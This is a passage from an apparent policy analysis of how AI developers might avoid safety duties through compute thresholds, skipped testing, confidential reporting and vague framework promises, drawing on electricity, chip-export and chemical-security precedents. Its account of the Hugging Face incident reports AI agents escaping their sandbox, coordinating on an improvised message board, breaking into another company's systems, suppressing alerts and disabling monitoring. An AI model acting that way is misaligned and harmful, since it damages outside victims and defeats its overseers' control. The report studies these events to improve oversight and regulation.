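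Revenue is easier to verify because companies already have it audited. The obvious way to avoid a revenue threshold is to change the corporate structure, for example by putting the model in a separate company that earns little. SB 53 blocks the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. The revenue threshold still excludes an independent laboratory with billions in investment and few sales, although that laboratory's weights could be just as dangerous to lose. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using measures of company size for this reason, and give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation with an influential model. A laboratory with low revenue isn't necessarily avoiding the duties, since it may have nothing to sell yet. The leading developers earn far more than California's $500 million threshold and are unlikely to give up most of their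 sales to escape the heavier duties.

Measured capability is closest to what security rules are meant to address, but the result depends heavily on the test. A developer that wants a low score can give the model few attempts, little compute or no tools, and report the score truthfully. Outsiders could repeat the test if they had access to the model, though Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which risk tests should be trusted. A developer might also choose not to test at all.

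For every trigger, it matters who decides whether a company has reached it. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide this for themselves. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies do nothing and outsiders can't tell whether they had to.

### Have AI developers done any of this?

This research contains no documented case of a developer keeping a model below a threshold to avoid a duty. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do this but name none that has. Ansari's September 2026 review of existing thresholds also collects arguments about loopholes, not reports of their use. Threshold avoidance in AI is therefore a prediction from models like the one above.

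An absence of known cases is weak evidence that developers haven't kept models below a threshold to avoid duties. Developers rarely publish exact figures for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26, too few to reveal a gap just above a threshold. Motive is also hard to establish. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they spend more compute on answers to improve them. They would do both without any rule, so a capable model just under the threshold is little evidence of avoidance unless internal plans mention the threshold.

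### Power companies that listed few critical assets

In the American electricity industry, companies drew the line themselves. NERC, which writes standards for the North American grid, required them to list their "critical assets", the facilities whose loss would affect the grid's reliability. Each company identified these assets using a risk assessment it had designed itself. Most of the security duties applied only to computer systems connected with those assets, so a company that listed none avoided most of the work.

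In April 2009, before audits of companies' lists of critical assets began, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, sent the industry the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of separate companies had listed at least one critical asset (Assante, 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). The figure was 29% among companies that owned or operated power plants and under 63% among those that owned transmission lines.

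Part of this was expected, because most of the smaller companies owned nothing that mattered much to the wider grid. Assante suggested that engineers may also have made an honest mistake. They design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, so they may have concluded that no single component was critical. But an intruder could take over many components at once, or misuse equipment instead of switching it off. Assante still thought that companies had left out assets that qualified, and asked them to start by assuming that everything was critical and then rule things out.

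NERC later replaced the companies' own assessments with 17 fixed criteria. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved them in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), on the grounds that the companies' methods "generally do not adequately identify Critical Assets". FERC projected from an industry survey that the number of critical control centres would rise from 425 to 553, or 74% of the total. Two utilities objected that the new thresholds were based on voltage and megawatts rather than on a facility's importance. People make much the same complaint about compute thresholds.

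The survey and the projection show that many companies left out assets that a fixed rule would include, but not how much of this was deliberate. A frontier developer that decides for itself whether its model has reached a dangerous capability could similarly misjudge it, either deliberately or by honest mistake.

The fixed criteria gave power plant owners a new incentive to split up their control systems. The criteria covered plants with at least 1,500 megawatts at one site, about 146 generators with 29% of US capacity according to FERC's *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011). Within those plants, the duties applied only to computer systems shared by enough units to affect 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. Dale Peterson's *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012) describes how owners could divide a plant's controls so that no single system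 reached the threshold. Peterson warned that this would replace an expensive but predictable compliance process with an engineering analysis whose limits were much less certain. The grid security consultant Alrich (2015) wrote that almost every compliance specialist from a generating company who discussed the subject talked about splitting a plant to move it from medium to low impact.

Alrich (2018) argues that splitting a plant's control systems in this way isn't a loophole. If one system controls all three 600-megawatt units of an 1,800-megawatt plant, an intruder in that system can cut off the whole plant. After a proper split, the intruder can cut off only 600 megawatts, just as at a small plant. Auditors look closely at whether a claimed split is real. Neither Peterson nor Alrich gives a count of the plants involved, so it's unclear how many owners separated their systems well.

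The grid rules have also become more gradual. NERC's *CIP-002-8* sorts systems into high, medium and low impact, and regulators are still adjusting the thresholds between them. The Federal Register (2026) cites a field test of 22 companies on both sides of one threshold, which found that none of them could disrupt the grid enough to justify a medium rating.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

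Avoidance of export controls on AI chips is easy to see because the manufacturer advertises it. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. By November Nvidia had a version of its A100 chip for Chinese customers, the A800. According to the technology site techyes (2022), it had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* quotes Nvidia as saying that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

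That was true, but it did little to serve the rule's purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that the A800 and the later H800 performed not far behind the restricted chips. By late 2023, it was clear that Chinese organisations were using the H800 to train AI without significant problems.

In October 2023, the US then changed what it measured. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, which is roughly computing power relative to chip size. Officials said this would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The density limit was also meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system, a reason quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping certain chips just under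 the line, which created a small duty below the large one, as in the gradual version of the example.

Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20, which the Institute for Progress describes as designed specifically to comply. The H100 and H200 exceed the newer performance limit almost tenfold, so slowing the connections between chips was no longer enough. Nvidia still avoided the restrictions, but it had to give up much more performance than under the first rule.

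US export rules issued in January 2026 remove much of the incentive to design chips that stay below the threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, the US grants licences only for chips that are also readily available domestically, and it caps sales to China relative to US sales. This effectively rules out chips made only for China.

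Nvidia's response took about a month to become public, and the US took about a year to answer it. A compute threshold would probably take longer to correct, because anyone can read a chip's specifications but few outsiders know how a developer trained a model.

### When avoidance is the point

Many chemical plants avoided coming under federal security rules, and the government welcomed this. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that held at least that quantity had to report it, and the department then decided whether the site was high-risk.

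By July 2012, more than 1,800 sites had removed all their listed chemicals, and more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough that they no longer counted as high-risk. Another 4,425 sites were still covered. Spaulding presented these numbers to Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2012) as evidence that the programme had made the country safer.

The reasoning is sound because the duties were triggered by the amount of a chemical on site, which was very close to the hazard itself. A plant that removes all its chlorine leaves none for terrorists to steal, and one that cuts its stock reduces what an attacker could release, even if it only wanted to avoid the paperwork.

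The numbers deserve more caution. Spaulding was a senior official of the department and was defending its budget, which the subcommittee proposed to cut. Some sites may have changed their stocks for business reasons. Others may have moved chemicals to a different site, or switched to smaller and more frequent deliveries, which puts more of the danger on the road. The testimony doesn't separate these possibilities. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also reports that GAO found in 2015 that the department had judged the risk from toxic chemicals using unverified data from the sites. Even a trigger based on the hazard does little good if companies can misstate it.

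The lapse of the programme's legal authority in July 2023 could have provided a test, because stocks should have risen afterwards if the rule had been holding them down. An industry survey, the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, found that companies expected to reconsider their stocks, but not whether they would raise or lower them. HSToday carried the government's complaint that it no longer knew where the dangerous chemicals were. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, officials had not assessed the effects as of June 2026 and no longer kept the old data in a form that GAO could readily review.

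For AI, the closest equivalent to a stock of chlorine is a dangerous capability. If duties start when a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can avoid them by leaving the relevant research out of the training data. The weights would then be less useful to a terrorist who stole them, which is a better result than guarding a more dangerous model. By contrast, a developer that uses distillation to stay below a compute threshold may have a model as dangerous as one above it, with less protection.

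The same idea applies to exposure to theft. If a duty grew with the number of machines that hold a copy of the weights, or the number of employees who can read them, developers could most easily avoid it by deleting copies and removing access. An inspector would have to confirm that they had done so, as auditors do with a divided power plant.

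## Testing and incident reporting: when knowing about a problem is costly

A developer can also avoid a duty by never finding out that it applies. If extra protection becomes compulsory once a test shows a dangerous capability, a developer that skips the test has no result that would trigger the requirement. Incident reporting has the same weakness. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so a company with poor logs may never detect the incident that would start the reporting period.

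A company that knew about a danger and did nothing usually faces heavier liability in court than one that didn't know. That seems fair, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to discourage tests, detailed logs, written warnings and frank investigations, because any of them could later prove that the company knew.

### The price of finding a flaw

Suppose a developer's system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2. A test costs 1 and always finds the flaw if it exists. Disclosing and fixing it then costs 30. If nobody finds the flaw, it causes harm with probability 0.1, in which case the developer pays 200 in liability.

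Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a problem, which would cost 30 to deal with. Testing then costs 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 on average. If the developer doesn't test, a problem has a 10% chance of causing an incident that costs the developer 200, so not testing costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4 on average, and the developer prefers not to know. But if the incident would cause 1,000 in harm to the public, the average public harm from not testing is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, which easily justifies spending 7 on testing.

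One remedy is to make disclosure cheaper. If disclosing and fixing a flaw costs 10 instead of 30, the expected cost of testing falls to 3 and the developer tests. Any figure below 15 would have the same effect. Another remedy is to double the liability of developers that failed to test. Not testing then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1 × 400 = 8, so testing is again cheaper.

The two remedies differ if the developer can test, find the flaw and conceal it. With no extra penalty for concealment, doing this costs the developer 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 5.

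| Rule | Test, disclose and fix | Test and conceal | Don't test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 5 | 4 | Don't test |
| Disclosing and fixing costs 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Disclose and fix |
| Double liability for not testing | 7 | 5 | 8 | Conceal |
| Double liability for concealing | 7 | 9 | 4 | Don't test |
| Double liability for both | 7 | 9 | 8 | Disclose and fix |

Making disclosure less burdensome works even if nobody can detect concealment. Punishing developers for failing to test restores testing, but it produces disclosure only if concealing the results also leaves them worse off. The fourth rule, which punishes only developers who knew about a problem, is closest to how courts often treat punitive damages, and under it developers are still best off not knowing.

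The law can't remove the whole cost of 30, because part of it is engineering work and delay. The rest might be fines, lawsuits, bad publicity or restrictions on a model after someone reports a way around its safeguards. If the engineering alone cost more than 15, testing wouldn't be worthwhile in this example, however lenient the law was.

The example also assumes the developer itself loses nothing when the flaw causes harm. If it lost another 200 in damaged systems and lost customers, not knowing about the flaw would cost it 8, and it would test even without a rule. Developers also need test results to build and sell their products. The incentive to stay ignorant should therefore be strongest for flaws that mainly hurt outsiders.

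### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them for hacking ability. This is the best-documented case of an AI developer finding out about a problem too late. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August.

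| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline. Evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
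| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI staff therefore had evidence of a problem about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incident response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This looks more like a failure to pass information on than a decision to avoid it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone ignored the signs to escape a legal duty.

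OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it did not run it on these evaluations. When it later ran the software on the records, it concluded that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the terms of the example, OpenAI had a test and didn't run it. OpenAI gave no legal reason for this, and it now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above a set capability use tools.

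Accounts differ on which company told the other about the attack. OpenAI wrote that it detected the activity itself and informed Hugging Face on 20 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes a different account to OpenAI, in which it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The order matters because a company that finds its own problem has a better claim to leniency than one that hears about it from the victim.

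### Did SB 53 require a report?

California's AI law apparently did not require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped their sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

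The exclusion might not cover OpenAI's test. One category in the statute requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion is for evaluations designed to elicit that behavior, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deceit. But a prosecutor would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk. Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell only the state, not the public or other possible victims.

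Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the incident that the law was still strong but there was more work to do. By September, he was calling the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure is weaker evidence of openness because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and could eventually have traced it to OpenAI. The harder cases are incidents that no outsider notices. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had nothing to report, and Meta and Google have since confirmed break-ins by their own models.

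### What the independent investigators could look at

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate alongside its own staff. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

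OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. It invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. This is more access than a company worried only about lawsuits would probably give. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

But the investigators studied the agents rather than the company. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training, so METR did not examine why the warning in late May went no further. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

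METR acknowledged in a footnote that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting and editing. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to limit the harm that disclosure does to those developers, and the footnote is direct evidence that this can affect what the public reads even when the company cooperates.

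METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they started with a narrower investigation.

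### Investigations and lawsuits

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises a letter in which attorneys general from 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents and protect employees who reported harmful conduct. They also wanted the testing to stop until OpenAI could show that the testing was safe. A demand to preserve documents discourages a company from deleting logs, but it can't recover logs the company never kept.

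On 29 September, a public interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding proof of something one strongly suspects, and courts often treat it as knowledge. This is how the law already deals with strategic ignorance, but wilful blindness is hard to prove, and it doesn't cover a company that never suspected anything because it never looked.

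California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" could matter a good deal, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs it knew about.

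Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with redacted messages and already public material. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and objected that the state was singling it out for a difficulty every major AI lab had identified.

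The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is tiny for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for example one for each customer the company misled. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and either could cost much more than the penalties.

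### Does candour help or hurt in court?

In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column from October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argued that AI companies' honesty about danger would count against them. Product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a harm, and punitive damages on whether it knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. A company that publishes warnings supplies evidence of both. They expected corporate lawyers to push for less candour, and called this "the rational legal move".

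The counter-argument is that a company can point to its warnings as evidence of care, because it discussed the dangers often and took steps to reduce them. On this view, the warnings hurt a company only if it didn't act on them.

California's complaint partly supports the first argument. The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and Boone reports that it also cites two more recent disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The lawsuit cited both within weeks. In a separate case over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside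 and outside the company.

But California also criticizes OpenAI for saying too little. It alleges that reassuring statements about safeguards misled the public, and it treats the undisclosed incidents as a reason for suspicion. A lawyer reading the complaint might advise a client to publish fewer warnings, or to publish every incident and make fewer reassuring claims, since either would reduce some legal risk.

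A company's incentives depend on how courts treat it when it finds, discloses and fixes a problem. If courts count disclosure in its favor, only concealment becomes more expensive, but if each report simply becomes evidence for the next plaintiff, disclosure does too. Courts have not yet answered this question in any of these cases.

Evidence law already offers some protection. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent earlier. This rule protects the decision to fix the problem, but not necessarily the report explaining what went wrong. In a blog post on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote "could have". A cautious lawyer would notice the difference because "should have" comes closer to admitting fault, though there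 may be no legal reason for it.

### Have developers become less open since?

As of early December 2026, there is no clear evidence that the lawsuits have made developers less open. California sued less than three weeks ago, and the other cases are only a few months old.

Some signs point towards secrecy. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, describes an incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Asked about such delays, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Around the start of October, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident.

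OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. One said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. If his account is right, other employees have a reason to tell evaluators less. But Koch and the co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, and the public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them.

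The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is also hard to interpret. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. The gap shows that voluntary disclosure was incomplete, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI published its findings about disabled monitoring after LASST had sued and the state had served a subpoena. It has also committed to more monitoring, which will create more records of misbehavior. Its responders must now pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A developer trying to avoid learning about problems would be unlikely to choose that rule. But OpenAI announced the rule before the lawsuits, so a better test is whether it still publishes what the monitoring finds.

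### Lawyers and breach investigations

The effect is better documented among companies that suffer ordinary data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators.

American law protects many of a company's communications with its lawyers from disclosure, along with many documents the lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire technical investigators after a breach, so that an opponent in court can't obtain their findings. But the protection is uncertain. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach. The bank had shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators, which weakened its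 claim that the report was mainly for litigation.

According to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, lawyers respond by limiting what investigators write and who reads it. They often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to produce a written report. They may keep the findings from the client's technical staff. They may also hire investigators who don't know the client's network, because an existing supplier looks less like part of a legal team.

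Each of these steps can help a company defend itself in a lawsuit but leave it more exposed to another attack. The engineers who have to repair the network may never read the best account of how the intruder got in. Insurers also lose the information they need to work out which protections prevent breaches.

The study documents what lawyers and investigators do in another setting, but it doesn't measure how many later breaches result. OpenAI clearly departed from this pattern by publishing a technical report with recommendations and letting outsiders publish their own. It might behave differently after an incident that no other company had already announced, in which case the least publicized incidents would have the thinnest records.

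### Ways to make knowledge less costly

Most remedies make disclosure cheaper by giving up some power to punish or to inform the public.

| Remedy | What it changes for the developer | What it gives up in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for prompt reports | Lower penalties after disclosure | Punishment for careless mistakes |
| Confidential reports | Less bad publicity and fewer lawsuits | Scrutiny by victims, customers and researchers |
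| Narrow definitions | Fewer reports to write | Warnings from near misses |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealment is riskier | Little, though some secrets may leak |
| Safe harbour for audit findings | Lower penalties for problems it finds itself | Full penalties for past violations |

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of unsafe events since 1976. Pilots and others send the reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension from the aviation regulator, even if the regulator finds a violation. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots with a recent violation. The regulator gives up penalties for some careless flying in order to learn about mistakes that might cause a future crash.

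AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots, while a useful description of an incident at a frontier developer would often identify the company. The aviation system also protects mostly individuals, while an AI scheme might excuse a company with billions in revenue. Copying aviation's exclusion for deliberate conduct would help, and so would having an agency other than the attorney general receive the reports.

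**Confidential reports.** SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality reduces bad publicity for the developer, but the state can still enforce the law. However, a confidential report on the Hugging Face incident would have done little for other companies whose systems the agents had entered, unless the state warned them. A law could keep the full report confidential while requiring the developer to notify victims promptly.

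A reporting law needs a narrow definition of which incidents are worth an official's time. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic agent behavior. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent 10 hours on each, it would need about 100 full-time staff for a year, and it could easily miss the serious reports among the trivial ones.

SB 53 avoids this flood of reports by setting a very high bar, which the Hugging Face attack did not meet. A regulator could instead require full reports for any unauthorised access to an outsider's system and a regular count of all other incidents by type. The count would have revealed most of the difference between 27 and 80 without requiring 53 more full reports. Developers could still misclassify some incidents, so someone would have to check a sample.

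Whistleblower protection makes concealment riskier because employees can safely report a hidden flaw. In the example, concealing a flaw costs 5, while disclosing and fixing it costs 7. If an employee has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw, any penalty above 20 for hiding it raises the cost of concealment above 7. But not testing still costs only 4, and employees can't expose a flaw that nobody has found. Protection works better alongside a duty to test, because employees can then also report skipped tests.

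*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for protection and weakened the safeguards. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect an engineer who speaks frankly to an outside evaluator, which is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

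**Safe harbours for audits.** Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. That fits the example, in which a developer weighs the consequences of disclosing against those of staying quiet. Leniency seems to work best when a company also expects to be inspected.

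The policy may not lead companies to disclose their most serious problems. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned paperwork. A company can earn goodwill by reporting a paperwork violation while avoiding a search for anything worse. An AI safe harbour should therefore depend on how thoroughly the developer tested, and not just on how many problems it reported.

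Any reward for reporting a problem should also depend on fixing it. The encryption exemptions rewarded hospitals for buying a tool, whether or not staff used it carefully. The EPA's policy rewards a company for finding and correcting a particular problem before an outsider would probably have found it. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI might have qualified by reporting and fixing what its team saw in late May, but it came forward on 21 July, after the victim had announced the breach.

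## Published security promises: vague wording and withdrawn commitments

California fines a large developer for breaking its own safety and security framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, and the state can more easily prove that a developer broke them. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by making its promises vaguer, without changing how it protects its models.

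### Why a precise promise costs more

Suppose a developer promises that no single employee will be able to copy its model weights. It intends to keep the promise but has a 20% chance each year of failing to do so. A proven violation would cost it $10 million, including a $1 million fine and $9 million in legal fees and lost customers. Because the promise is precise, the state has a 50% chance of proving a violation if one occurs. The promise therefore costs the developer an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million = $1 million a year.

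The developer could instead promise "appropriate measures against insider theft" without changing its behavior. If the state then had only a 5% chance of proving a breach, the expected cost would fall to $100,000. The expected cost would be zero if the developer made no promise.

A larger fine increases the difference in cost. If the fine rises to $10 million, the precise promise costs $1.9 million a year and the vague one costs $190,000.

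Precise promises also have benefits. Customers may pay for them, and managers who want better security can use them to win arguments inside the company. If those benefits are worth more than $900,000 a year in the original example, the developer will still choose the precise wording. SB 53 also prevents developers from promising nothing, because it requires a framework that covers ten topics, but developers can decide how much to say about each.

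### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of this part of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The company was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

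OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which protections the company will apply, and "High" is one of its levels. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that reaching this level required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, these safeguards are meant to prevent misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

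OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that autonomy didn't matter. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

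That reading made the duty depend on something OpenAI couldn't measure well. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, not as a capability the company formally tracks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

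Some evidence in the system card supports the Midas Project's position. US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The evidence is inconclusive because the testers were experts who may have guided the model.

The safeguards themselves are less disputed. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but it reviewed the records afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI has already conceded much of the group's case.

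Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity beforehand. OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex was public by early December 2026. In November, the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but that accusation was part of the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The same lawsuit also alleges that general assurances about safeguards were misleading, so vague wording carries some legal risk too.

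The dispute shows that a company can use ambiguity in its framework as a defence, but not that OpenAI wrote the clause vaguely for that purpose. The framework dates from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. The next version will be better evidence of OpenAI's intent, because the company will have written it knowing that a breach can lead to a fine. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing that version in August.

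### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic changed its promises openly and keeps a public list of the changes, which makes them easier to follow. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly for models that could help people with modest expertise and resources make chemical or biological weapons.

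On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state, as well as sophisticated insiders with no link to a state. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

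The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights, and anyone could then run a copy without safeguards. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak it discovered, but it could not recall published weights. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop company insiders.

Fear of a fine under SB 53 can't explain this change, because the law did not yet exist. The timing suggests a different incentive, since a company spends almost nothing on a conditional promise until the condition is about to be met, and then it has to either pay for the protection or change the promise. An innocent explanation is that people read a requirement most carefully when they are about to carry it out.

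Outsiders noticed the exception because Anthropic had named the attackers it meant to stop. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not doing the same and cited Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. A company that never names the attackers it means to stop has no such promise to withdraw, so it avoids both the legal risk and criticism for withdrawing one.

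### The end of the pause commitment

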